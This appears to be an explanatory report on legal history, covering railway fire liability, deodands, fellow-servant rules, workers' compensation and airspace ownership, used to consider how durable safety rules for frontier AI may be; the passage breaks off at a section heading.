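# When Law Gives Way to New Technology, and What That Predicts for AI Safety Rules

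## What does it mean for the law to give way to a new technology?

People often already hold legal rights against what a new technology does. Steam railways threw sparks and smoke onto farmland whose owners could sue a neighbour for doing the same. Aircraft crossed land whose owners, on a traditional reading of the law, also owned the sky above it. Radio stations played music that belonged to composers, and cars took over streets that pedestrians had an equal right to use. In all four cases, legislatures and courts cut back some of these older protections and left others in place. In this report, a protection gives way when a legislature or court abolishes it, narrows it or turns it into a right to money. This history bears on how long the rules that governments are now writing for AI will last.

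### The legal terms

Most of the protections in these cases belong to tort law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes as the law of acts and omissions that cause legally recognised harm to people or property.

Trespass is entry on another person's property without permission, and the owner can sue without proving any damage. In 1835 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled for a landowner whose neighbour had wrongly believed the land was his own and sent a surveyor across it, holding that trodden grass was injury enough. The rule still has force. LSD.Law's *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes* recounts how a mobile home company crossed the land of an elderly Wisconsin couple who had refused it permission. A jury put their loss at $1, and in 1997 the state's highest court upheld a further $100,000 in punitive damages.

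Nuisance is unreasonable interference with the use of a neighbour's land, for example by smoke, noise or vibration. It can happen without anyone entering the land. *Modern Nuisance Law from a Historical Perspective* (Palmer, 2015) dates nuisance law back almost a thousand years. Whether interference is unreasonable depends partly on the place, and nineteenth-century English judges expected people who lived in a town to tolerate the trade around them.

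Negligence makes a defendant liable only for failing to take reasonable care, and the injured person must show that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, however careful they were. American courts apply a form of strict liability to businesses that sell defective products. One of their reasons, according to an earlier edition of the same briefing, the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2019), is that a business can often bear the loss or insure against it more easily than a customer can. The choice matters most for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, because the victim bears those losses under negligence and the defendant bears them under strict liability.

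Two further doctrines can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed. The first, statutory authority, bars claims over harm unavoidably caused by an activity that a legislature authorised. English judges limit this defence by requiring the defendant to prove that the harm was inevitable, given the scientific knowledge of the time and what was practicable at reasonable expense.

A recent dispute about sewage shows how the test works. A water company had around 100 outfalls into the Manchester Ship Canal, some of which discharged foul water when its system overflowed. The canal's owner threatened to sue, and the company replied that the Water Industry Act 1991 barred such claims unless it had been negligent or had deliberately done wrong. Seven judges unanimously disagreed, according to the summary in the UK Supreme Court's *The Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd*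 (2024). The discharges were not inevitable, because better infrastructure would have prevented them. The judges also would not treat an Act as taking away a property right unless its words did so expressly or by necessary implication.

Preemption is the displacement of US state law by federal law. Congress can write it into a statute, or courts can infer it from a statute's structure and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) gives locomotive equipment as an example of a field where federal law leaves no room for state rules. It also cites *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the US Supreme Court held that a federal regulatory scheme barred certain state-law claims about car safety, although the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. Since most American tort law is state law, preemption can remove an older protection much as statutory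 authority does in England. It can also remove a safety rule that a state has written.

### The right to forbid and the right to compensation

A neighbour who wins a nuisance case may get an injunction, which is a court order to stop the activity, or money. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, built a general theory on this difference. Under a property rule, or right to forbid, the holder can stop an activity unless somebody buys their consent at an agreed price. Under a liability rule, or right to compensation, anyone may destroy what the holder has if they pay a value set by a court or other public body, even if the holder objects that the price is too low. Both rules can protect the same house. A private buyer needs the owner's agreement, but a government using eminent domain, its power to take land for a price, does not.

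For example, suppose a railway line is worth 1,000 a year to its company after running costs. It crosses 50 farms, and the smoke and fires cost each farm 10 a year, or 500 in total. The company and the farms together are still 500 a year better off with the line.

If the company is immune from suit, it runs the line and keeps the 1,000, and the farms bear the 500 in losses. If each farm has a right to compensation, the company still runs the line, but it pays the farms 500 and keeps 500. The farms then end up where they started, provided the court has valued their losses correctly.

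If each farmer can forbid the line, the company needs 50 signatures. No farmer will sign for less than 10, so the company must pay at least 500, and probably more. Suppose 49 farmers have agreed to take 10 each, payable once trains are running. The company would then owe them 490, and it would still gain by paying the last farmer anything less than 510. That farmer loses only 10 from the line, so he can hold out for almost the entire surplus of 500, while the 49 who signed early get none of it. Every farmer can work this out, so each would like to sign last. If all 50 ask for 21, the total is 1,050 and the line never opens, although any price between 10 and 20 per farm would have left everyone better off.

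The rules also differ in how they treat a line that ought not to run. The right-hand column below changes only the line's value, which is now 400 a year, less than the harm it does.

| Legal position | Line worth 1,000 a year | Line worth 400 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each farm can forbid it | Runs only if all 50 farms settle for 1,000 or less in total; the company bears the 500 and probably more | Does not run |
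| Each farm has a right to compensation | Runs; the company bears the 500 | Does not run |
| The company is immune | Runs; the farms bear the 500 | Runs; the farms lose 500 so that the company can gain 400 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the 50 farms could together pay the company, say, 450 a year to close the line. Each farm would pay 9 to save 10. But any one farmer does better by leaving the other 49 to pay, so the farms may never make the deal.

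In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) pointed out that harm of this sort runs both ways, since sparing the farms means hurting the railway. He then showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the legal rule would change who ended up richer but not what people did. In an illustration from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a railway would gain $50 from running a second daily train, which would cost a farmer $60. If the railway owes the farmer nothing, the farmer pays it $51 not to run the train. If the railway has to pay for the damage, it doesn't run the second train anyway. Coase's larger point was that real bargaining is often expensive, and then the legal rule determines whether the trains run.

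Liability for negligence falls between compensation and immunity. If reasonable care would prevent 200 of the 500 in damage, a company liable only for negligence must take that care or pay the 200, and the farmers bear the other 300. A company with statutory authority is in much the same position, because the defence covers only harm the company could not have avoided.

Calabresi and Melamed thought the cost of bargaining was perhaps the most common reason for giving people a right to compensation rather than a right to forbid. In their example, 1,000 people own plots on a tract that a neighbouring town wants for a park. The owners value the land at a total of $8 million and the townspeople value it at $10 million, but owners who hold out for more money can block the purchase. Accidents are a more extreme case, since no driver can negotiate beforehand with everyone he might run over.

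But compensation can fall short for anyone whose loss is unusually large. Suppose one of the 50 farmers values quiet so much that he would not have sold it for less than 60 a year. Damages of 10 leave him 50 worse off every year. Calabresi and Melamed accept that official valuations overpay some people and underpay others. Scholars have kept arguing about when each kind of right works better. *Optional Law in Property* describes many follow-up articles that reject Calabresi and Melamed's preference for rights to forbid where bargaining is easy, and property scholars who defend it.

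English judges have not settled the matter either. An injunction is a standard remedy for a continuing nuisance, but a court may award damages instead. Chen (2026), in *The Unfinished Architecture of Private Nuisance*, counts the principles for choosing between them among the questions the Supreme Court has left uncertain. In the canal case, the judges accepted that an order to build expensive sewers might upset the regulator's control over the company's spending. A court could instead award damages for past and future pollution. The canal's owner therefore kept its right to sue, but may no longer be able to use it to stop the pollution.

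### Four outcomes

When a technology runs into an older protection, the result is usually one of these:

1. Lawmakers or judges abolish the protection. Its former holders bear the harm, like the farms beside the immune railway.
2. The protection becomes a right to compensation. The activity goes ahead, and a court or statute sets the price. For music and other copyright works the usual device is a compulsory licence, which lets anyone use the work for a fixed fee without the owner's consent.
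3. The protection survives, and the technology pays or adapts. The company buys consent, changes its design, or goes on paying the damages it always owed.
4. Lawmakers or judges restrict the technology. They may ban it outright or limit where, when and how people use it.

Money can change hands in both the compensation outcome and the survival outcome, but only in the compensation outcome has the holder lost the power to refuse. A landowner who could once forbid flights overhead, at least in theory, and can now only claim money for them has a right to compensation instead of a right to forbid. The usual example is the farmer in the US Supreme Court's *Causby* case of 1946. A composer who could refuse permission before radio and can still refuse a broadcaster has kept the whole protection, however much the broadcaster pays.

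Narrowing a law abolishes part of it. A legislature that replaces strict liability with negligence abolishes the claim only for accidents that care would not have prevented. Restriction can also be partial, and it can come with a payment to the technology's owner. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that earlier writers on pollution had missed the possibility of letting neighbours stop a polluter if they compensate him. In the railway example, a public body could close the line worth 400 and charge each farm 8 a year to make up the company's loss. Each farm would save 10. Courts are badly placed to organise such a levy, so Calabresi and Melamed expected political bodies to do it.

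A legal protection can also shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it, when judges rule that a new technology falls outside the wording of an existing law. David Friedman's *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001) gives an example from copyright. Some courts held that a machine-language program stored on a chip was not a "writing" because no human was meant to read it, and they cited an old ruling about player-piano rolls as precedent. A legislature that dislikes such a result has to act to reverse it.

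### Older protections and safety rules

The rights discussed so far are ones people held before the technology arrived. A safety rule, by contrast, is written for a particular technology to prevent harm from it, such as a rule that trains must have a certain kind of brake or that pilots must hold a licence. Coase treated this kind of direct regulation as an alternative to private rights and bargaining over them. For example, a government can deal with smoke by requiring smoke-preventing devices or forbidding the burning of coal.

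A private right to sue and a safety rule differ in ways that affect how they end. A farmer whose crops have burned has a reason to sue and can do it himself. A safety rule usually depends on inspectors, and the people it protects may never learn that they needed it, so it can remain law but have little effect. A rule is therefore durable only if it stays in force, officials enforce it, and it still covers what its authors meant it to cover after the technology changes.

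The people a safety rule protects also cannot normally sell that protection. A passenger cannot agree to let the railway skip the brakes in return for a cheaper ticket. Calabresi and Melamed put entitlements of this kind in a third category, which they called inalienable. They justified it partly on the grounds that some harms affect too many people for bargaining or valuation to be practical, and that others fall on future generations, who cannot bargain. So the most common compromise with an older protection, replacing it with compensation, is hardly available for a safety rule. A legislature that wants to relieve an industry of a safety rule is more likely to repeal or delay it, add exemptions, or cut the inspectors' budget.

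Courts also treat old property rights and safety rules differently. According to the canal judgment, which Hearsay (2024), an Australian legal journal, reprints at length, pollution statutes have never been a reason to cut down private rights in nuisance. An old property right survives a new statute unless the statute removes it in express words or by necessary implication, as when Parliament authorises a refinery that nobody could run without causing some nuisance. A safety rule has no comparable protection, since the legislature that made it can remove it by an ordinary vote, and this makes safety rules look more fragile. But trespass and nuisance developed long before locomotives and aeroplanes, and applied at full strength they might have stopped both. People who write a safety rule know which machine they are regulating and can write a rule that the industry can tolerate.

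The best-known cases of law yielding to technology mostly involve protections that existed before the technology did. Most of the rules that governments are writing for developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, are safety rules for the technology itself. The railways' success against their neighbours therefore does not show that AI companies will escape safety legislation. That would follow only if whatever moved judges and legislators against the older protections also works on rules written for the new technology. Earlier safety rules for dangerous machines are the natural place to test this.

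Older legal protections, such as copyright and negligence law, also apply to AI companies, and there the comparison with railways and radio is much more direct. Some lawyers want AI governed mainly by such laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), for example, defends leaving new technologies to old, general rules that judges adapt case by case, and warns that early legislation is prone to capture by the industries it regulates.

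## Who paid for the harm that railways did?

Steam locomotives threw red-hot cinders from their chimneys, and in dry weather the cinders set fire to crops, woods and barns beside the line. Railway engineers knew this from the start. In 1836 George Stephenson, who had built some of the first lines, told a House of Lords committee that sparks had set fire to a farmhouse the previous summer, and that he had had to pay part of the damages as a director and shareholder. Isambard Kingdom Brunel told the same committee that companies paid their neighbours to "keep it quiet". Over the following decades the companies learned that they could often win in court instead of paying.

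### The same fire under different Acts

The companies' main legal defence, statutory authority, began with *R v Pease* (1832). The directors and enginemen of the Stockton and Darlington Railway faced prosecution for public nuisance because its locomotives, which ran beside a turnpike road, startled horses and caused carriages to overturn. But the company's solicitor had put a clause in its second Act of Parliament that expressly allowed steam locomotives, and the judges reasoned that Parliament must have accepted the harm that locomotives unavoidably do. Wilde's *Railway Sparks* (2019) traces how judges extended that reasoning from horses to fires.

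The leading fire case, *Vaughan v The Taff Vale Railway Company* (1860), came from South Wales, where sparks from an engine burned eight acres of woodland beside a branch line. The company had paid the landowner for earlier fires. Both sides accepted that it had done everything practicable to make the engine safe, but the trial judge, Baron Bramwell, still let the jury find it liable. He thought that if locomotives regularly started fires despite every precaution, running them was itself blameworthy, and that Parliament could not have meant to grant "a right to throw lighted coals on adjoining land". A higher court disagreed, holding that a company with authority to use locomotives is not liable for spark fires if it has taken every precaution that science can suggest and has not managed the engine negligently.

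Eight years later a locomotive on the Festiniog Railway burned a haystack and the building that housed it. The 1832 Act authorising the line did not mention locomotives. In *Jones v Festiniog Railway* (1868) Mr Justice Blackburn held the company strictly liable, under the new rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* that people who keep dangerous things on their land must pay if those things escape and do damage. Blackburn had also sat in the 1860 case, where he ruled for the railway because Parliament had authorised its engines.

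The last of the three cases, *Powell v Fall* (1880), concerned a steam traction engine on a public road. The engine's owners pointed to the Locomotive Act 1861, which regulated such engines, and asked for the same protection as a railway. Bramwell, by then an appeal judge, refused and added that the decisions protecting the railways had been wrong.

These cases come close to an experiment, because the harm and its cause were the same each time, but who bore the loss depended on the wording of an Act. The comparison between the two railways is cleaner than the comparison with the road engine, because the engine's owner had not paid for a track or bought land from the neighbours, and because Bramwell had long disliked the railways' immunity. But only one railway lost, since nearly every other company had the clause that protected it. The victims in all three cases wanted money and did not ask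 the court to stop the engines, so the right that landowners lost in 1860 was a right to compensation for fires that reasonable care would not have prevented.

Neighbours who suffered from vibration did worse. They could rarely prove negligence, because careful driving does little to stop a heavy train from shaking a house. In *Hammersmith and City Railway Co v Brand* (1869) the House of Lords held that the railway legislation gave compensation for damage caused by building a line, but not by using it. Lord Colonsay said he would have expected the statute to mention compensation for the running of trains if Parliament had intended it. Bramwell had advised the Lords to rule the other way, arguing that a railway that could not pay for the harm it did was not a benefit to the public.

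Scholars disagree about whether Parliament intended to protect railways from liability for fires. Coase, whose 1960 article used spark fires as an example, attributed the railways' immunity to government action. A. W. Brian Simpson, a legal historian, replied in the 1990s that judges had created the defence. The parliamentary record before 1860 mostly supports Simpson. The 1836 committee recommended that railways should pay for fires through a short and cheap procedure, but Parliament never enacted it. In 1842 Lord Howick tried to add a clause on fires to a railway safety bill, but William Gladstone, the minister in charge, doubted that the law was as unfavourable to landowners as Howick claimed and left it out. Parliament once explicitly preserved a railway's liability for fire, in an 1836 Act for a short line into central London. The Act also required a wire hood on every chimney, with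 gaps of no more than an eighth of an inch, but the promoters ran out of money and never built the line.

### What juries heard about spark arresters

After 1860 a landowner could still win by proving negligence, so the result depended on what reasonable care required. Wilde used local newspapers and company archives to follow many trials that never reached the law reports. Most concerned the spark arrester, a wire mesh over the chimney or inside the engine that caught cinders. Arresters also obstructed the draught, which made engines weaker and less economical.

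Early judges held railways to a demanding standard. In *Piggot v Eastern Counties Railway* (1846) they treated the fire itself as strong evidence of negligence and the lack of a spark arrester as "abundant" evidence of it. At that point negligence differed little from strict liability. After 1860 the companies gradually shifted the burden onto their neighbours. Judges told juries to weigh the risk of fire against the cost and trouble of preventing it, and in 1893 the House of Lords confirmed that the victim had to prove negligence. In nuisance cases, such as those over smoke, the burden of proof lay on the company, so fire victims were in a weaker position than smoke victims.

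Railway companies also knew far more than the people suing them. In an 1892 trial over crops worth £1,164, the Great Western Railway called several of the country's leading locomotive engineers, while the other side had a former superintendent of a shipping company and a man who had spent most of his career on Indian railways. The jury took ten minutes to find for the company. In the 1893 case the company admitted that it had never tested its new blast-pipe together with an arrester, so the victim could not prove that the combination would work, and nobody could make the company run the test. A poor precaution could even leave a company worse off in court than none. In an 1877 case, the engine's arrester had holes so large that two witnesses had shaken hands through one, and the jury awarded £200 in damages.

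Lawsuits over fires blamed on engine sparks had very different results. In 1900 a train with two engines burned about six acres of oats, and witnesses saw sparks coming only from the front one. The second engine had an extended smokebox, a newer design that the company had fitted to a tenth of its fleet. The judge noted that foreign railways had adopted the design because they were strictly liable and wanted to "protect their own pockets", and the jury found for the victim. A year later a different judge and jury rejected nearly identical arguments from the same barrister. Farming newspapers reported the second verdict as a warning not to sue.

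The judge in 1900 was right about foreign law. Prussia made its railways strictly liable for damage in 1838, within days of opening its first line. French courts reached much the same result by treating running a dangerous business as a fault in itself, and French regulators required equipment to reduce sparks. One British railway director wrote to *The Times* that French expresses with extended smokeboxes ran ten per cent faster than any comparable British service. Both countries kept building railways, so it is hard to argue that British companies could not have survived paying for fires.

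It is less clear that strict liability produced better engines. American and Australian courts mostly applied negligence, as English courts did, and still treated a spark arrester as the minimum precaution. Several American states required one by statute. Railways in both countries crossed dry land where a fire could spread for miles, and American engines often burned wood, which throws more sparks than coal. The greater the danger, the more a company had to do to meet the same negligence test.

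### The Railway Fires Act 1905

Insurers often refused to cover crops within 100 yards of a line, and by 1900 farmers had organised. The Bedfordshire Chamber of Agriculture collected reports of burned crops, hedges and thousands of trees, and local chambers passed resolutions calling for legislation. Arthur Jeffreys, a landowner and Member of Parliament, introduced a bill to make railways strictly liable for damaged crops, which took four attempts to pass. The government backed the bill in 1905, but a committee rewrote it after the railways lobbied heavily. Sir Frederick Banbury, chairman of the Great Northern Railway, was one of the committee's most active members.

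The final Act made railways strictly liable for fires on farmland and in plantations, up to £100. It did not cover buildings or moorland. Farmers had seven days to give notice of a claim, and the companies gained the right to enter neighbouring land and clear vegetation near the track. Owners had to prove negligence to recover for a barn or for any loss above £100. Ministers defended limiting the Act to crops by saying that farmers had a special grievance. Wilde points out that if farmers could claim for barns, there was no good reason to refuse other owners of buildings beside the line.

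Coase took the Act's narrow scope as evidence that Parliament wanted the railways to keep most of their immunity. Wilde finds some support for this view in the debates, since railway interests were well represented and members knew that the existing law favoured the companies. The evidence of a deliberate choice is therefore stronger for 1905 than for the nineteenth century.

The limit rose to £200 in 1923 and stayed there until 1981, when it rose to £3,000. In the 1930s a farmer complained to the Ministry of Transport that the London and North Eastern Railway had offered less than half the cost of replacing his burned fence. The same company refused to pay for a dress that a cinder had burned, and an official wrote privately that it should have done the "gentlemanly" thing. A few people with large losses still sued for negligence. During the Second World War, one farmer won a claim for £4,630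 of crops because better smokeboxes had become available and the company had not fitted one. Wilde found no evidence that the Act gave the railways any further reason to fix the problem.

### Deaths on the railway

Until 1846 an English family had no legal claim for a relative's death. A passenger injured by a railway company's negligence could sue, but his claim ended if he died. Under a separate, older rule, an inquest jury could declare that an object or animal had caused a sudden death. The owner then forfeited it or its value to the Crown, or to a local lord who held the Crown's right. Lawyers called the forfeited thing a deodand, meaning a gift to God. In one medieval case it was a stair worth sixpence, from which a drunken man had fallen.

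Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* describes how deodands had become obscure by the time of the railways, until inquest juries began to use them against the companies. A law magazine reported that in 1840 the sums had reached £500, £800 and finally £2,000. The best-known case followed the accident in Sonning Cutting on Christmas Eve 1841, when a Great Western train ran into a landslip. The company had put the third-class coaches directly behind the engine, and the heavy goods wagons at the back crushed them. Eight or nine people died, depending on the account. Against the coroner's wishes, the jury blamed the company and set a deodand of £1,000.

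The families probably received none of the money. *The Times* reported that the friends of the dead would get £100 each, and some of them petitioned the local lord of the manor, who replied that it was doubtful whether the money would belong to him. The company's accounts show payments for the injured passengers' hospital bills but none to him. Railways also challenged large deodands before the Court of Queen's Bench, which threw out several on technical grounds, including one of £800 in 1842. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and radical politician who founded the medical journal *The Lancet*, asked the Attorney General in advance whether a £2,000 deodand would survive and was told that it would, but the judges quashed it.

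Parliament abolished deodands in August 1846. Eight days later, the Fatal Accidents Act gave the dependants of a person killed by someone else's wrongful conduct a right to claim damages. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Act's sponsor, Lord Campbell, told the Lords that juries could now teach careless companies "a proper lesson".

Kirton-Darling is more sceptical. Railway interests had lobbied for abolition, which took away a sanction that local jurors, many of them working people, could impose soon after a death and close to where it happened. A family instead had to bring an expensive civil case, prove negligence and show a financial loss. The courts did hear more claims from passengers' families, but workers' families fared badly because judges held that workers accepted the dangers of a job by taking it.

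Even so, I don't think the deodand was a strong protection that the railways escaped. It gave families no right to payment, the higher courts were already dismantling it, and Wakley, who had tried to use it against a railway, also wanted to change it. The reform took power from inquest juries and gave passengers' families a legal claim they had never had.

### Did American judges subsidise industry?

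In the United States, the main argument is about injured people rather than burned fields. Most legal historians agree that American law was harder on accident victims in 1870 than in 1820. On the usual account, courts replaced strict liability with negligence in that period. The historian Morton Horwitz called this a hidden subsidy. State legislatures had openly supported canals with debt and monopolies, but open support for railroads would have required higher taxes and a political fight. Judges could achieve a similar result by leaving the cost of accidents with the victims, whom Horwitz described as "the weakest and least active elements in the population". The historian Lawrence Friedman made a milder claim, that judges shared a general enthusiasm for railroads and did not need to conspire.

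Three defences made the change harsher (Gifford, 2018, *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*). Under contributory negligence, a victim who had been even slightly careless recovered nothing. Under assumption of risk, a worker who knew about a danger and stayed in the job could not recover damages if it injured him. The fellow-servant rule prevented workers from suing their employer over a colleague's negligence, though a passenger hurt by the same mistake could sue. A South Carolina court adopted the rule in 1841, and Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts stated it most famously in *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842). Shaw argued that a worker was as likely as the employer to notice a careless colleague. That may be true in a small workshop, but it is much less plausible on a railroad, where a driver might never meet the man who set the points.

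Gary Schwartz, a law professor, tested the subsidy claim by reading every published appellate tort case from nineteenth-century New Hampshire and California. He found signs of negligence law before 1830, which would make the later change more gradual than Horwitz thought. He also found judges who were reluctant to excuse dangerous conduct on economic grounds, uneasy about contributory negligence, and often generous to people suing railroads. Richard Posner surveyed tort opinions from 1875 to 1905 and found no systematic bias in favor of industry. He concluded that the rules broadly encouraged companies to take precautions that were worth their cost.

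Gifford replies to Schwartz that New Hampshire and California were not where the law was mainly being made, and that the sample leaves out New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania. He adds that, whatever Schwartz's cases show, by the late nineteenth century victims generally had to prove negligence and then overcome the three defences. Even if the negligence rule was efficient, as Posner argues, it could still have been a subsidy. If strict liability would have held railroads back by more than the accidents justified, a judge who wanted efficiency and a judge who wanted to help railroads would have chosen the same rule. But Gifford does not accept Horwitz's emphasis on class, and thinks judges were responding to the growing cost of accidents and the usefulness of the machines.

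Horwitz's version requires the most evidence. *Twice-Told Tales* (Wahl 2002), an economist's critique, says that Horwitz needs, among other things, an accurate account of the earlier law, a fair picture of what would have happened without the change, and evidence that judges acted on a shared intention. Wahl thinks he fails on every count. Friedman's version does not depend on a shared plan, so the last objection does not apply to it, but it still depends on the earlier law having been strict.

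These scholars all relied heavily on appellate opinions, which cover only disputes that somebody appealed. Russell (1991), in *Historical Study of Personal Injury Litigation*, collected counts from trial courts, where very few people sued over injuries.

| Trial court | Period | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| St Louis, Missouri | 1820–1865 | Torts were 2.7% to 7.0% of civil suits |
| Chippewa County, Wisconsin | 1854–1864 | Torts were 1.7% of civil suits (5 of 291) |
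| New York County | 1870 | Torts were 0.6% of judgments (32 of 5,102) |
| New York County | 1910 | Torts were 11.8% of judgments |
| Alameda County, California | 1880–1910 | Personal injury suits were 2% of all actions |

The Charleston court most likely to hear claims against South Carolina's first railroad received three personal injury suits in about seven years. The railroad was unsafe, and its first locomotive exploded six months after entering service, injuring four workers, including an enslaved man who died. A passenger hurt when an axle broke sued for $5,000, lost, and had to pay $29 in costs.

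These figures weaken both sides of the dispute. If hardly anyone sued before 1870, generous appellate judges helped few victims, and harsh ones saved the railroads little in damages. Companies paid some people voluntarily, but nobody has a good count of those payments. Harsh rules may have discouraged claims, but there were other obstacles. Many states did not let the parties to a case testify until the middle of the century or later, and courts usually forbade lawyers to work for a share of the winnings. A study of New York that Russell cites attributes the later growth in suits mainly to injured people becoming less willing to bear the loss themselves.

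Russell also objects to what Schwartz left out. In a second study, covering South Carolina, Maryland and Delaware, Schwartz again described the law as humane, but he treated enslaved people and railroad workers as exceptions. Cases about enslaved people made up 14 of the 18 South Carolina personal injury appeals before 1860. Railroad workers were among the people most likely to need the law's help. In 1889, one in 117 train workers died on the job and one in 12 was injured. One of Schwartz's examples of strictness towards railroads, *State v. Tupper*, also resembles the Festiniog case. The company lost because its charter did not allow steam engines on that stretch of track.

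The subsidy claim is therefore strongest for workers. Schwartz himself accepted that the fellow-servant rule was harsh on them. The evidence that judges favoured railroads over passengers and neighbours is much more mixed.

### How injured workers won compensation

Some states repealed the fellow-servant rule by statute within a few decades. In 1908 Congress passed the Federal Employers' Liability Act, which abolished the rule for railroad workers covered by the Act. Those workers still had to prove that the railroad had been negligent, but their own carelessness now reduced their damages instead of eliminating them. Congress later removed the defence of assumption of risk.

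Most other workers instead came under workers' compensation laws, which 43 states adopted between 1911 and 1921. These laws made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault and removed the three defences. In exchange, workers gave up jury trials and damages for pain and suffering, and accepted limits on compensation for lost wages. The Railway Fires Act similarly gave an organised group payment without proof of negligence, up to a limit.

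Employers agreed partly because courts and legislatures were already cutting back the fellow-servant rule, and companies feared large and unpredictable jury awards without it. Unions and reformers wanted injured workers to be paid without having to prove fault inside a factory or rail yard. Under the old system, 40 to 60 per cent of what employers spent on accident compensation went to lawyers, courts and insurers' administration. The new laws replaced juries with administrative hearings, and lawyers took at most 5 per cent of what workers received.

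Gifford reports that employers' total liability rose under the laws even though the average payment fell. By 1917 workers were filing more than 350,000 claims a year. But employers gained protection against a ruinous verdict in any single case.

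## How did landowners lose the sky above their land?

Railways could buy the strips of land they needed or get a statutory power to take them, but aeroplanes needed to cross everybody's land. Lawyers had repeated for centuries that whoever owns the soil also owns everything above it, up to the heavens. If judges had applied those words literally, one flight across the United States would have trespassed on thousands of properties. American lawmakers and judges eventually took away landowners' claims against flights at ordinary cruising heights, without compensation, but left them a right to payment when aircraft flew low enough to spoil the use of their land.

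### What the maxim was for

The Latin maxim is *cujus est solum, ejus est usque ad coelum*. In *Swetland v. Curtiss Airports Corporation* (N.D. Ohio 1930), Judge Hahn traced the words to Accursius, a commentator on Roman law in Bologna around 1200, who was discussing how to keep tombs clear of overhanging buildings. Edward Coke, a seventeenth-century writer on English law, adopted the maxim and cited three old cases for it. They concerned the ownership of six young goshawks, some stolen title deeds, and herons nesting on land that the Bishop of London had leased out.

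Later disputes were also about space close to the ground. Owners complained of eaves and cornices that dripped rain into their gardens. In 1874 an English judge quoted the maxim after one horse kicked another through an iron fence. In 1902 an Iowa court held that someone had trespassed by reaching an arm over a boundary, and in 1906 New York's highest court let a landowner recover the space taken up by a telephone wire strung 20 to 30 feet above his land. Balloons came up only in passing, as in 1815, when Lord Ellenborough doubted that a board overhanging a garden was a trespass because, if it were, a balloonist would be liable to the occupier of every field he crossed.

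A landowner's right to forbid intrusions overhead works well enough when one neighbour's cornice overhangs a garden, but it is unworkable for aircraft. If a 2,500-mile route crossed a new property every quarter of a mile, an airline would need 10,000 consents, and any one owner could hold out for a high price, like the last farmer on a railway line. A right to compensation would have avoided the holdouts, but it would have been worth almost nothing for flights at 10,000 feet, because they do the owner almost no harm.

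### Parliament and Congress act first

One section of Britain's Air Navigation Act 1920 barred anyone from suing in trespass or nuisance merely because an aircraft flew over their property at a height that was reasonable in the circumstances, or over the ordinary incidents of such a flight, as long as the operator followed the air navigation rules. In return, the Act made the aircraft's owner strictly liable for material damage to people or property on the ground. A farmer whose barn was hit by a falling aeroplane did not have to prove negligence, though he would have had to if a locomotive had burned it.

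American legislators moved piecemeal. In 1919 a senator proposed letting landowners collect damages for flights over their land. In 1921 a national body that drafts model state laws approved one for aviation (Simoneau 2023, *Airspace Ownership Controversies in the United States*). It confirmed that landowners owned the space above their land, but gave the public a right to fly through it unless an aircraft flew so low that it interfered with the owner's existing use of the land or space, or put people or property below in imminent danger. Twelve states had adopted the law by 1930, and 23 had enacted its airspace provisions by 1944.

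Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. It gave the public a right to fly through "navigable airspace", which it defined as the air above the minimum safe altitudes prescribed by the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary set these altitudes at 1,000 feet over towns and 500 feet elsewhere, except for take-off and landing. The higher figure was meant to leave a pilot room for an emergency landing. Under the Act's definition, this safety rule for pilots also set the lower limit of the public's right to fly. Some lawyers objected that an altitude chosen for safety had nothing to do with who owned the air.

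### Four courts, several answers

The statutes left rights to the air near airports unsettled, and landowners there began to sue. In *Smith v. New England Aircraft Co.* (1930), a Massachusetts couple objected to planes crossing their land as low as about 100 feet, though they did not claim the whole sky. Chief Justice Rugg upheld the public right to fly at the prescribed heights, reasoning that landowners gained more from aviation as travellers and customers than they lost as owners of high, empty air. Flights at 100 feet were a trespass because the regulations did not authorise them, but the couple still failed to get an injunction. According to Time's *Sky the Limit?*, that was largely because the planes crossed dense brush and woods, and the couple had not shown that low flying caused them material discomfort.

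The *Swetland* case began in Ohio in 1929, when the owners of a 135-acre country estate with buildings worth about $115,000 sued an aviation company nine days after it bought the farmland across the road for an airport and flying school. Judge Hahn refused to treat the airport as a nuisance in itself. He wrote that the Swetlands had enjoyed quiet only because of how their neighbours happened to use the land, and "must now yield to change and progress of the times". But he ordered the company to stop blowing dust towards the house and dropping advertising leaflets on the grounds.

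He also ruled against flights over the estate below 500 feet, even for take-off and landing, which alarmed the industry. Approved aircraft had to be able to glide at least seven feet forward for each foot of descent, so a plane crossing the airport's edge at 500 feet needed up to 3,500 feet more to land. Time reported that airmen estimated the average airport would have to be that much longer and wider. On appeal in 1932, the federal judges stopped treating a fixed altitude as decisive and divided the air into two layers. A landowner had the prior claim to the lower air that he might reasonably expect to use. In the upper air, he could sue in nuisance only if flights unreasonably interfered with his enjoyment of the surface.

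Georgia's Supreme Court was friendlier to pilots. It held in 1934 that a pilot passing beyond the space an owner could possibly occupy was in "free territory", and it would not infer a trespass from a complaint of "low" flying that gave no altitude. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went furthest in *Hinman v. Pacific Air Transport* (1936). The Hinmans owned 72½ acres in Burbank, California, and claimed the first 150 feet of air above their land for present or future use. They alleged that two airlines flew over it at under 100 feet, and as low as five feet at one edge. The court dismissed their suits for an injunction and $90,000 from each airline. Judge Haney wrote that an owner has as much of the space above him as he uses, "but only so long ...". Low flights were unlawful only if they did actual damage, and the Hinmans had not described any.

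A trespasser on foot is liable even if he only tramples grass, but after *Hinman* an owner in those states had to prove that a plane flying just above the grass had caused harm.

Haney also wrote that the maxim "never was the law". This view avoided a problem he had raised earlier in the opinion, that if the maxim were the law, there might be serious doubt whether a state could constitutionally change it by statute. If landowners had never owned the high air, nobody had taken anything from them or owed them compensation. Hahn had reasoned in a similar way six years before.

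### The chicken farm

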